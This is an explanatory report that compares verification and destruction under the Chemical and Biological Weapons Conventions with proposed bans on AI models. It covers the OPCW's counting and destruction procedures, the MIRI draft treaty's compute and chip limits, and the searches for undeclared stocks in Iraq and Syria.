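# Banning AI models and banning chemical and biological weapons: how copyable weights differ from physical stockpiles

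## What the two kinds of object are and what a ban requires of them

International law bans chemical and biological weapons, and under the chemical ban states have declared their stocks, opened them to inspectors and destroyed them. Some legislators and researchers now want to ban certain AI systems. The experience with weapons applies only partly, because a weapon is a quantity of matter and a trained AI model is a computer file.

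Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army site in Maryland, once stored sulfur mustard, an oily liquid that blisters skin and lungs, in steel cylinders about two metres long called ton containers. The Arms Control Association lists 1,818 of them at the site, and ATSDR, the US agency for toxic substances, gives their total contents as 3,249,740 pounds, or about 810 kg per cylinder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of a leading open AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at about one terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. Someone who sends that file to another computer still has it, whereas trucking a container away from Aberdeen leaves one fewer there. The Army eliminated the Aberdeen stock by destroying the mustard between April 2003 and February 2006, but erasing a model from one disk doesn't affect the copies on other disks.

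### Chemical and biological weapons

A chemical agent is a poisonous substance that a military intends to use as a weapon. A munition is the shell, bomb or mortar round that delivers it. A stockpile is all the chemical agents and munitions a state keeps, including agent stored in bulk. The Army's depot at Pueblo, Colorado, kept its mustard agent in two sizes of artillery shell and one of mortar round, according to the National Academies' *Description of Munitions in the Pueblo Chemical Depot Stockpile*. The radio station KRCC (2019) reported that there were more than 780,000 of these munitions and that one 155 mm shell held 11.7 pounds of mustard agent. At that amount per shell, one Aberdeen container held enough for about 150 shells.

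The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon more broadly than everyday usage does. The term covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to make them), munitions designed to release such chemicals, and equipment designed for use with those munitions. Each counts separately, so an empty shell designed to release a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon. A chemical is exempt if its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and if the type and quantity fit that purpose. Whether a drum of a toxic chemical is a weapon therefore depends partly on what its holder intends to do with it. A separate category, old chemical weapons, covers munitions made before 1925 and those made from 1925 to 1946 that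 have deteriorated too far to use.

States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must destroy any they have, along with the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to declared sites, and any party can request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any place in another party's territory. The convention has 193 parties, according to NTI, a US nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last that any party had declared.

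The Biological Weapons Convention is older and much shorter. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins (poisons that living things produce). The treaty's first article, which the National Academies reprint, covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". As with chemicals, the ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium in amounts suited to making a vaccine. A party that has biological weapons must destroy them or divert them to peaceful use.

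No inspectorate checks whether a party to the Biological Weapons Convention has complied. A party that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security agreements and found that the biological one has no formal process for inspection or verification. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential to any agreement on AI. The Soviet case is good evidence that a promise without inspection can fail unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that inspectors would have found the programme, since germs are hard to inspect for reasons specific to them.

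### AI models

The models at issue are neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. A current model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte.

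Computers set a model's weights through training. Starting from more or less arbitrary values, they run the network on examples from a huge collection, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat these steps many times. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they can resume after a hardware failure or go back to an earlier version. During training, the weights are also stored on many chips at once, so, as Barnett points out, a large model exists in numerous copies before its developer has released anything.

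Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a cluster of a few to run. A training site is something like a weapons factory, large and hard to hide, but the model it produces can run almost anywhere. The comparison is imperfect because the chips used for training can also run lawful models for the public.

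Who holds the weights depends on how the developer distributes the model. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access, so customers can get answers without having the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download and cannot recall it. People who have the weights can make derivative models by training the original further, compressing it or merging it with others. Someone with access only to the answers can use distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. This gives the new model some of the old one's abilities without any transfer of weights.

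### Five requirements of a ban

A ban on any object works only if states can define the object, declare what they hold, count it, destroy it and keep it from returning. The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for all five.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by both purpose and quantity, and the quantity helps show the purpose. A state with several tonnes of mustard agent can't plausibly say that it needs them for medical research. The number of copies of a model gives no similar evidence, because one copy has every ability that a thousand copies have (though a thousand can serve more users at once, given enough chips), and a chemistry student and a poisoner may use the same weights. The drafters of a ban on models would have to choose some other test. They could name a particular model, but would then have to decide which derivatives the name covers. They could ban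 any model with a given dangerous ability, which comes closest to the actual worry, but Scher and colleagues note that no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. Or they could limit the computation used in training, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger.

Next, within 30 days of joining, a state must declare to the OPCW whether it has chemical weapons and give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory, together with any transfers since 1 January 1946. It must then give inspectors access to the weapons, and from that point it may not move them except to a destruction facility. This last rule keeps the count valid, because the declared stock can only shrink. But someone can make more copies of a model an hour after the inspectors leave, without any factory or delivery of raw material that they might have noticed.

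The convention requires states to start destroying their weapons within two years of joining and to finish within ten years of its entry into force. A state then has 30 days to certify that it has destroyed everything, and it must report and destroy any weapons found later. The equivalent for a model is deleting every copy, including checkpoints and backups, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

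To keep the weapons from returning, the convention requires states to destroy the factories and extends the ban to precursors. A state that wanted its mustard agent back would have to rebuild a plant, obtain ingredients and fill munitions again, and the time this would take is called the reconstitution time. For a model, that time depends on whether a copy survives. A party that has kept a hidden copy only needs to load it onto suitable chips, while a party that has deleted every copy has to gather the data, hardware and staff to train the model again. An inspector who can't tell whether a party has kept a copy therefore doesn't know its reconstitution time.

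### Proposals for AI

No treaty bans any AI model. The agreements that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, reached in 2026 deal with other matters. In September the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how that will work.

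National bills go further. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes US and British bills against superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. One US bill would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. As domestic laws, these bills would bind no other country.

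The fullest proposal for a treaty is the fifteen-article draft that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Its *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other states would join later. The two countries would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body under the council would track chips and monitor training. The treaty would also allow challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

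The limits are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps that make up training. A developer could train freely below 10²² FLOP but would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the technical body may grant exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology. Leading developers were already training above that limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

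Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly because training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after two years, 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model that had earlier required 9 × 10²⁴. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets the technical body adjust the thresholds.

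Under the draft, existing models may keep running. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and because developers have published the weights of many, Scher and colleagues write that preventing their use "is not feasible". They think large modifications can be prevented, so the draft caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's outline of the fifteen articles includes no duty to delete a model.

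Under this draft, states would declare and count chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The threshold follows from the training limits. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. States would submit a register of their clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They could destroy chips only under supervision and with a certificate, and monitors at the chip factories would add new production to the count. The draft can match all five requirements of a weapons ban because a chip, like a ton container, is in one place at a time.

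Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, could expose sensitive information to inspectors and carries some risk of abuse by authoritarian governments. They also wrote that the political will for it did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the conference version, published under the same title in July. The plan lets people keep running old models on the assumption that none of them could cause a catastrophe. Once someone has trained a model that could, the plan's limits on training are no longer enough, and Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control inference too.

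## How declared chemical weapons are counted and destroyed

The US Army destroyed the last munition at its Pueblo depot on 22 June 2023. PEO ACWA, the defence office that ran the work there and at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, has published how many munitions of each type it destroyed, so Pueblo's stockpile is convenient to follow from declaration to certificate.

### The declaration

Part IV(A) of the convention's Verification Annex, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, sets the level of detail required in the declaration. The state must declare the total quantity of each chemical and give the name and geographical coordinates of every store, with a diagram marking its boundary and individual bunkers. For each store, the state must identify every chemical by systematic name, structural formula and registry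 number, and list the type, calibre and number of the munitions or containers that hold it and the nominal weight of chemical in each. It must also list empty munitions and the chemical they were intended to hold.

PEO ACWA's *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026) lists 780,078 munitions in Pueblo's stockpile: 383,418 shells of 105 mm calibre, 299,554 of 155 mm and 97,106 mortar rounds. They held 2,613.2 US tons of mustard agent, about 2,371 tonnes. Anyone can check such a total by multiplying the number of munitions by the weight of agent in each. At 11.7 pounds each, the 155 mm shells held about 1,750 US tons, two-thirds of the total, so the smaller munitions must have held the rest. PEO ACWA excludes 11 bottles of mustard from the total because they held samples and waste from the declared stockpile, and adding them would count the same agent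 twice.

Binary munitions are harder to express in tonnes because they contain no poison while in storage. Each keeps two ingredients apart until firing, when they mix and react to form the poison. The annex requires the state to name one ingredient as the key component and to calculate how much poison it would yield if all of it reacted. That weight goes into the accounts as though the poison already existed.

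A state must report past transfers for any year in which it gave or received more than one tonne of a chemical. It has to identify the other country, the dates and, as far as it can, the material's current location. Finally, it submits a general plan for destruction, with a yearly schedule and a cost estimate.

### Seals, samples and shipments

While declared weapons are in storage, the state's staff may do routine maintenance under OPCW monitoring, but they may not replace the agent or the munition bodies. Otherwise, a state could refill old shells with fresh agent and report the work as maintenance.

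Inspectors come promptly after the declaration to check the identity and quantity of the chemicals and the number of munitions. They may count everything at the site, everything in the buildings they pick, or every item of a type they pick. A state that had misreported one bunker couldn't steer the inspectors away from it. While they count, they put seals on the store that show whether anyone has removed stock.

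Counting shells doesn't establish what is inside them, so the inspectors also choose munitions for sampling. They attach a unique tag to each one that reveals any attempt to remove or alter it. Opening a tagged shell in a storage bunker could be dangerous. The state can wait until the shell reaches the destruction plant, as long as someone takes the sample before destruction ends.

The OPCW inspects each chemical weapons store until it is empty, with the help of instruments that stay on site. It gives 48 hours' notice of a visit and chooses stores so that a state cannot predict exactly when its own will be inspected.

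The state must notify the lead inspector at the destruction plant at least four hours before a shipment leaves for the plant. The notice gives the storage site, the types and quantities on board, the expected departure and arrival times, the means of transport and whether the load includes tagged munitions. Inspectors confirm the arrival and count the shipment again before it is destroyed. At the end of a phase of destruction, they count what remains. A missing shell would appear as a difference between two counts, and inspectors could use the shipping notice to narrow down where it went missing.

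The OPCW drafts an inspection plan for a destruction plant at least 270 days before destruction begins and visits the plant at least 240 days before. Inspectors get access again 60 days before the start to supervise the installation of their equipment and test it. They then have access for the whole active phase of destruction. They may monitor the arrival of munitions, the temporary holding area, the destruction process, the end-products and the mutilation of the metal parts, and they may ask for samples from any container.

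States normally have to destroy chemical weapons in plants designed for the purpose. But in October 2025, the OPCW's Executive Council authorised the on-site destruction of weapons in Syria that are too hazardous to store or move, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). The OPCW must still verify the destruction.

### Burning, neutralising and detonating

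A state may choose its own method, provided that the process is "essentially irreversible" and inspectors can verify it. The annex forbids dumping in any body of water, burial on land and burning in open pits, all of which armies once used widely. Burial can be reversed, because someone may dig the shells up. The US Army still has a unit to deal with such finds. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the unit examines suspect items and, if they contain chemical agent, destroys them near where they were found.

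Incineration uses high heat and oxygen to break the agent into simpler compounds. At the American incinerators, machines drained the munitions, and separate furnaces burned the liquid and heated the metal. Burning mustard, which contains carbon, hydrogen, sulfur and chlorine, produces carbon dioxide, water vapour and acidic gases. The plant washes the acids out of the exhaust with an alkaline liquid. The process leaves salty waste water, ash and scrap metal. Critics called the incinerators dangerous, while officials said that no nearby residents had been exposed to chemicals, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Army scrapping 4 US chemical weapons incinerators*.

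Neutralisation breaks the agent down in a liquid, at much lower temperatures. Workers mix mustard with hot water, or nerve agent with a strong alkali. The reaction leaves a large volume of watery waste called hydrolysate, which needs further treatment. At Pueblo, microbes in large tanks digested it. The plant heated the emptied shells to 538°C and sent them for recycling as scrap, according to CBS News. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Blue Grass shipped its hydrolysate to a commercial waste plant, and an earlier site at Newport, Indiana, sent its hydrolysate to one in Port Arthur, Texas.

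Both depots used steel detonation chambers for munitions that leaked or that the automated machinery couldn't safely take apart. Heat or explosive charges in the chambers destroyed each munition whole. Pueblo also used its chambers for the mortar rounds. The explosive parts that workers removed intact from other munitions went to a chamber in Alabama, which by April 2025 had destroyed 978,531 bursters and fuzes from Colorado and 68,757 rocket motors from Kentucky.

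### When a weapon counts as destroyed

Destruction takes many steps, and the OPCW and the state have to agree on the step at which a weapon counts as destroyed. PEO ACWA's *Chemical Demilitarization-Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives* (2019) describes the original agreement for the M55 nerve agent rockets at Blue Grass. The OPCW would issue a certificate of destruction once workers had separated the motor from the warhead, punched and drained the warhead, and sent the agent and the warhead to their separate neutralisation systems. In June 2019 PEO ACWA changed its plans for the rockets, and that autumn the OPCW issued a statement allowing for another way to destroy the empty warheads.

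The last rocket was counted as destroyed on 7 July 2023, but drained warheads with traces of nerve agent remained in storage. The U.S. Army's *BGCA supports delivery of final GB rockets* describes the depot's staff moving on to delivering these warheads once the full rockets were gone. PEO ACWA treated the warheads as contaminated waste and destroyed the last one on 11 September 2025, more than two years after the stockpile officially ceased to exist.

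The certificate is still valid despite this gap. A punctured, drained warhead is no longer a usable weapon, and the OPCW said at the time that it would keep monitoring the closure of both plants and the disposal of their waste. But "destroyed" refers to an agreed point in an industrial process, well before the last contaminated object is gone. A ban on models would need a similar agreement on whether a model counts as destroyed when its developer stops running it, erases the main file or erases the last backup.

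### The record, the deadlines and the cost

OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons, all the stockpiles that the convention's parties had declared. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), two members of the organisation's science staff, write in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* that the figure includes precursors as well as finished agents. The United States and Russia held nearly all of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, the United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes and Russia roughly 40,000.

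Although the total is given to the nearest ten kilograms, much of it comes from adding up declared fills rather than weighing the stock. For munitions, the declaration gives a nominal weight, which can differ from what is in a particular shell. If the shells at Pueblo had held 1% less than their nominal fill, that depot's total would have been about 26 US tons too high. The number of shells is much more certain.

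The convention set a timetable for destroying weapons based on its most dangerous chemicals, a class that includes mustard and the main nerve agents. States had ten years from April 1997 to destroy these weapons, with 1% due by the end of the third year, 20% by the fifth and 45% by the seventh. Because the stages are percentages, rivals with stocks of different sizes could shrink them at the same rate, and neither had to disarm first. Percentage stages would not work for an AI model, because any surviving copy could be used to make more.

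A state could ask to extend the final deadline, but only to April 2012. Both states with large stockpiles missed that date. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

The United States began destroying its chemical weapons years before the convention existed. Congress ordered the destruction of the stockpile in 1986, and the Army started in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, according to the Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*. The Army then finished six more sites on the mainland. The last was Deseret in Utah, where work ended on 21 January 2012 (Mahall, 2012, *CMA completes mission to destroy chemical weapons*). By then, three months before the treaty's final deadline, the Army had destroyed about 90% of the stockpile, according to the Pentagon magazine Defense AT&L (2012).

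The remaining tenth took eleven more years, largely because of a dispute over how to destroy it. In 1996, after public concern about incineration, Congress set up a programme to find alternatives. The Pentagon chose neutralisation for Pueblo, Colorado, in 2002 and for Blue Grass, Kentucky, in 2003. Its contractors then had to design, build and test two new kinds of plant, and destruction began only in 2015 at Pueblo and 2019 at Blue Grass. GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) had already found that cost and schedule depended mainly on whether states and local communities accepted the disposal method, and that agreement had consistently taken longer than the Army expected.

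Pueblo's main plant then shut down from September 2017 to June 2018 because of safety problems and equipment failures. Before the shutdown it had averaged 120 shells a day. At that rate, destroying the depot's 780,078 munitions would have taken almost 18 years. By late 2019 it was averaging 345 a day, which would have cut the total to about six years. In mid-2018 the contractor still expected to finish in August 2027. PEO ACWA bought three detonation chambers to destroy some of the munitions, and the work ended four years ahead of that estimate.

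The last tenth was also expensive. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (Proposed)* (2022) puts the cost of the two final sites at $13.6 billion, compared with a 2012 budget baseline of $10.6 billion. The 2022 figure works out to $4.3 million per US ton of agent, or about $25,000 to destroy the mustard in one 155 mm shell.

Most of this money went on the plants and their operation, and even a small stockpile needs a plant. By the estimates in PEO ACWA's 2019 report, destruction would cost about $2.4 million per US ton at Pueblo and about $13 million at Blue Grass. Blue Grass had a fifth as much agent as Pueblo, and its stock was more varied, with two nerve agents as well as mustard.

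Burning the weapons in Alabama, Arkansas, Oregon and Utah cost $10.2 billion, and demolishing the incinerators cost another $1.3 billion, according to Alabama Public Radio. Without adjustment for inflation, the burning in those four states and the work at the last two sites cost nearly $24 billion. That total leaves out three of the nine sites, but it equals the estimate for the entire programme that the Pentagon approved in September 2001, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Chemical Demilitarization Program* (2003).

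### Destroying the factories

The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, Part V of the Verification Annex, sets out how states must declare and destroy their production plants. The declaration covers each plant's owners and operators since 1946, its equipment, how many tonnes of each chemical it made, and how much it could produce in a year.

Inspectors can also use the production figures to check the weapons accounts. In a material balance, everything a state made or acquired should equal what it used, transferred, destroyed, lost and still has. If a factory made 1,000 tonnes and the state can account for only 900, inspectors need an explanation for the other 100.

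The state must first close each production facility by disconnecting the equipment, blocking pipes with metal plates so that nobody can add or remove chemicals, and cutting the road and rail links that heavy transport would need. Inspectors visit between 90 and 120 days after the convention takes effect for that state. They check the equipment against the inventory and install seals that would reveal a restart. They may return up to four times a year.

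The state must then physically destroy the buildings and equipment, including ordinary equipment that a civilian factory might use. At plants that made only metal parts for munitions, the state must destroy the specialised moulds and dies but may convert the buildings and standard machinery to lawful work. For factories that made the most dangerous chemicals, the annex measures progress by remaining production capacity, and it allowed ten years from 1997 to finish. The United States decontaminated and demolished its former production plants, according to the CDC.

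A few factories could be converted to peaceful use instead of being destroyed. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* describes conversion as an exception for cases of compelling need, and the conference of all parties must approve it. The owner has to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove the special features of the buildings. The converted plant can't make, process or consume chemicals on the convention's two most restricted lists. Inspectors then have unimpeded access at any time for ten years, after which the Executive Council decides what further checks to make.

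A state could also temporarily convert a production plant into a destruction plant. The annex then requires that restarting production take at least as long as it would at a closed factory under maintenance. Inspectors could judge the restart time by looking at which pipes and machines were missing.

### What made the accounts reliable

The procedures depend on physical facts, including that chemical reactions conserve mass. When water breaks down a tonne of mustard, the reaction uses about 230 kg of water and produces about 770 kg of thiodiglycol, an oily liquid, and 460 kg of hydrogen chloride, so the total mass stays at about 1,230 kg. A real plant adds far more water, and alkali to neutralise the acid, but the expected amount of thiodiglycol stays the same. If the operators held back a tenth of the mustard, the waste would contain about a tenth less thiodiglycol than expected. Inspectors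 can look for such a shortfall because they are allowed to watch the agent go in, examine the plant's operating records and follow the analysis of samples.

The weapons' bulk also helps inspectors. Stealing one tonne of mustard from Pueblo in 155 mm shells would have meant removing about 190 shells, which together weigh roughly eight tonnes. The shells were in known bunkers, and moving that many would have taken vehicles and people, so inspectors could concentrate on doors, seals and shipments.

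Destruction on this scale is also hard to fake or hide. The American plants needed environmental permits from state regulators, and citizens' commissions followed the work in Colorado and Kentucky. Thousands of shells had to pass through a few machines, slowly enough for inspectors to watch. By contrast, erasing a one-terabyte model can take a few hours or less and needs no special building.

Because destruction was slow and expensive, states had honest reasons to miss their deadlines, and a dishonest state could have given the same reasons. But delays did limited harm while inspectors could still see the remaining weapons. When the United States was about to miss its deadline in 2012 with a tenth of its stockpile left, the OPCW knew where those weapons were.

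These checks cover only weapons that a state has declared. Seals and counts at Pueblo could show that no shell had left the site, but they couldn't reveal a second store somewhere else. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, then concluded that the original declaration had been neither accurate nor complete.

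## Undeclared chemical weapons and the problem of proving absence

In May 2026, more than twelve years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors there found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that the former government had left off its declaration. Chemical weapons are bulky, but a state can still hide them. Inspectors look for hidden weapons by checking the state's accounts for gaps and searching for physical evidence.

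### The material balance

As a formula, the material balance that inspectors apply to declared factories is:

unaccounted = produced + imported − used − destroyed − lost − remaining

If the result is zero, the state's figures are at least consistent. If it is positive, either the state still has something it hasn't declared or one of the figures is wrong. (An AI model has no such balance, because copying adds to the stock without any production or import.)

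UN inspectors relied on this method in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It worked best for Scud missiles, which can carry chemical warheads. Iraq had bought 819 from the Soviet Union. In January 1999, UNSCOM, the UN commission that oversaw Iraq's disarmament until that year, reported Iraq's account of the missiles to the Security Council.

| What happened to the missiles, according to Iraq | Number |
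|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 |
| Used in tests and modifications, 1985–1990 | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone, July and October 1991 | 85 |

The entries add up to 819, so on paper nothing is missing. UNSCOM dug up debris from the missiles Iraq had destroyed on its own and identified 83 of the 85, leaving two unaccounted for. It could identify so many because a Scud is eleven metres long and has numbered parts, and the seller had kept records.

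Chemical agent is much harder to account for. Iraq declared that it had produced 3,859 tonnes and used roughly 2,540 tonnes in the war with Iran. Nobody weighed what the artillery fired, and a factory's output varies from batch to batch. Suppose the production figure is accurate to within 5% (193 tonnes) and the wartime figure to within 10% (254 tonnes). If the two errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 320 tonnes. The accounts could then balance exactly while the state still had 300 tonnes.

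The real error may have been larger. In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document recording how many chemical bombs the air force had dropped on Iran. Iraqi officials took it from her, and Iraq handed it over only in November 2002. Hans Blix, then head of UN inspections, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the document recorded about 13,000 bombs dropped, while Iraq had declared 19,500. The difference left another 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which Blix estimated would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. By comparison, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 690 tonnes. Nobody has ever found the bombs. Most likely they never existed, or the document left out some of the raids.

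A balance in tonnes can also miss a small stock. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent soon after the Gulf War. If each held as much as an American 155 mm shell, they contained about 2.9 tonnes. An error of just 1% in Iraq's production figure would be 39 tonnes, thirteen times as much. Inspectors could notice the missing shells only because they counted shells as well as tonnes.

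### Iraq's secret destruction

In April 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and to give them up for destruction under international supervision. Iraq declared part of what it had. That summer it destroyed much of the rest without inspectors present, and it admitted this only in March 1992.

Iraq eventually said it had destroyed 29,662 chemical munitions on its own, all but 854 of them empty, but it had few records to support the figure. UNSCOM could dig up and count the remains of munitions that Iraq had blown up and buried, but Iraq said it had melted down thousands of others, and inspectors could not count those from the scrap. Soil samples could confirm that workers had poured agent into the ground, but not how much.

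Iraq had also lied too often for inspectors to accept its word. Until July 1995, it denied having made biological weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Kamel told UN interviewers that his subordinates had destroyed all the banned weapons on his orders. This was largely true, but the inspectors had no way to confirm it.

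Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. In February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections, told the Security Council that many banned items were still unaccounted for. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, though he added that he couldn't exclude the possibility. By March the inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found a small number of empty chemical warheads but no stockpile. The United States and its allies, which had argued that Iraq was hiding weapons, invaded that month.

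The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government set up to look for banned weapons in Iraq, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed. Its investigators could question captured officials, who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. Some admitted that they had dumped anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991 and hidden this from UN inspectors because they feared how he would react if he found out. This was part of the reason the UN could not account for all of Iraq's anthrax.

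But Iraq was not entirely free of chemical weapons. C. J. Chivers reported in *The New York Times* in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical munitions there between 2004 and 2011. Iraq had made them before 1991, and they were scattered remnants rather than an arsenal ready for use, though some still injured the soldiers who handled them. Iraq had said it owned about 128,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, in January 1991. The 5,000 would be about 4% of that total, so they could have been missing from even good records.

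### Syria since 2013

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid Western airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to the Associated Press (2026), 26 locations. The chemicals left the country by ship in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

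In spring 2017, Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. Since the declared ingredients for sarin had left the country three years earlier, the government must have held some back or made more. The government had amended its declaration several times by 2017, and it made more amendments as OPCW inspectors asked about inconsistencies. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors had raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and resolved seven by February 2026. The other 19 involved "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified.

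The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors in. The OPCW now had information on more than 100 further locations that might have been involved in the programme, about four times as many as Assad's government had declared. Inspectors have been slow to visit them. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, and that the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026 because of the war with Iran.

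Even with a cooperative government, evidence can disappear. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the base was not yet safe to visit, so the OPCW advised the authorities to guard the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The authorities said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw pieces of metal that may have come from gas cylinders. Like the UN inspectors in Iraq, they had not witnessed the destruction and could not establish what had been destroyed.

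In May, inspectors visited undeclared sites in the coastal and central regions and found aerial bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, rockets of the type used at Ghouta, separately stored chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. Syria amended its declaration again. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the amendment added a production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents that inspectors had not known about.

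In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified in Syria since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, according to *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (The Algemeiner, 2026), so destroying them removed no poison. On 23 November a Syrian minister, Raed al-Saleh, announced that Syria had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision. The state news agency's report, *Al-Saleh* (Attal, 2026), doesn't specify when the missile was destroyed or whether it was filled.

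Inspectors are still searching. In November, they identified what they believe to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

### Traces that weapons leave

Chemical weapons contaminate the places where people make, store and use them. Sarin breaks down quickly in damp soil, but one of the products, methylphosphonic acid, can last for years and rarely occurs in nature. In 1992 investigators took soil from bomb craters near Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked in August 1988. British government chemists found traces of mustard agent and sarin breakdown products in the samples.

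Residues have also guided inspectors in Syria. A sample the OPCW took at an undeclared site in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products, and samples from another site that November showed signs of nerve agents. Impurities can link a poison to a particular source. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun, investigators from the OPCW and the UN compared the sarin with chemicals from Syria's declared stockpile and concluded that whoever made it had most likely used an ingredient from that stockpile.

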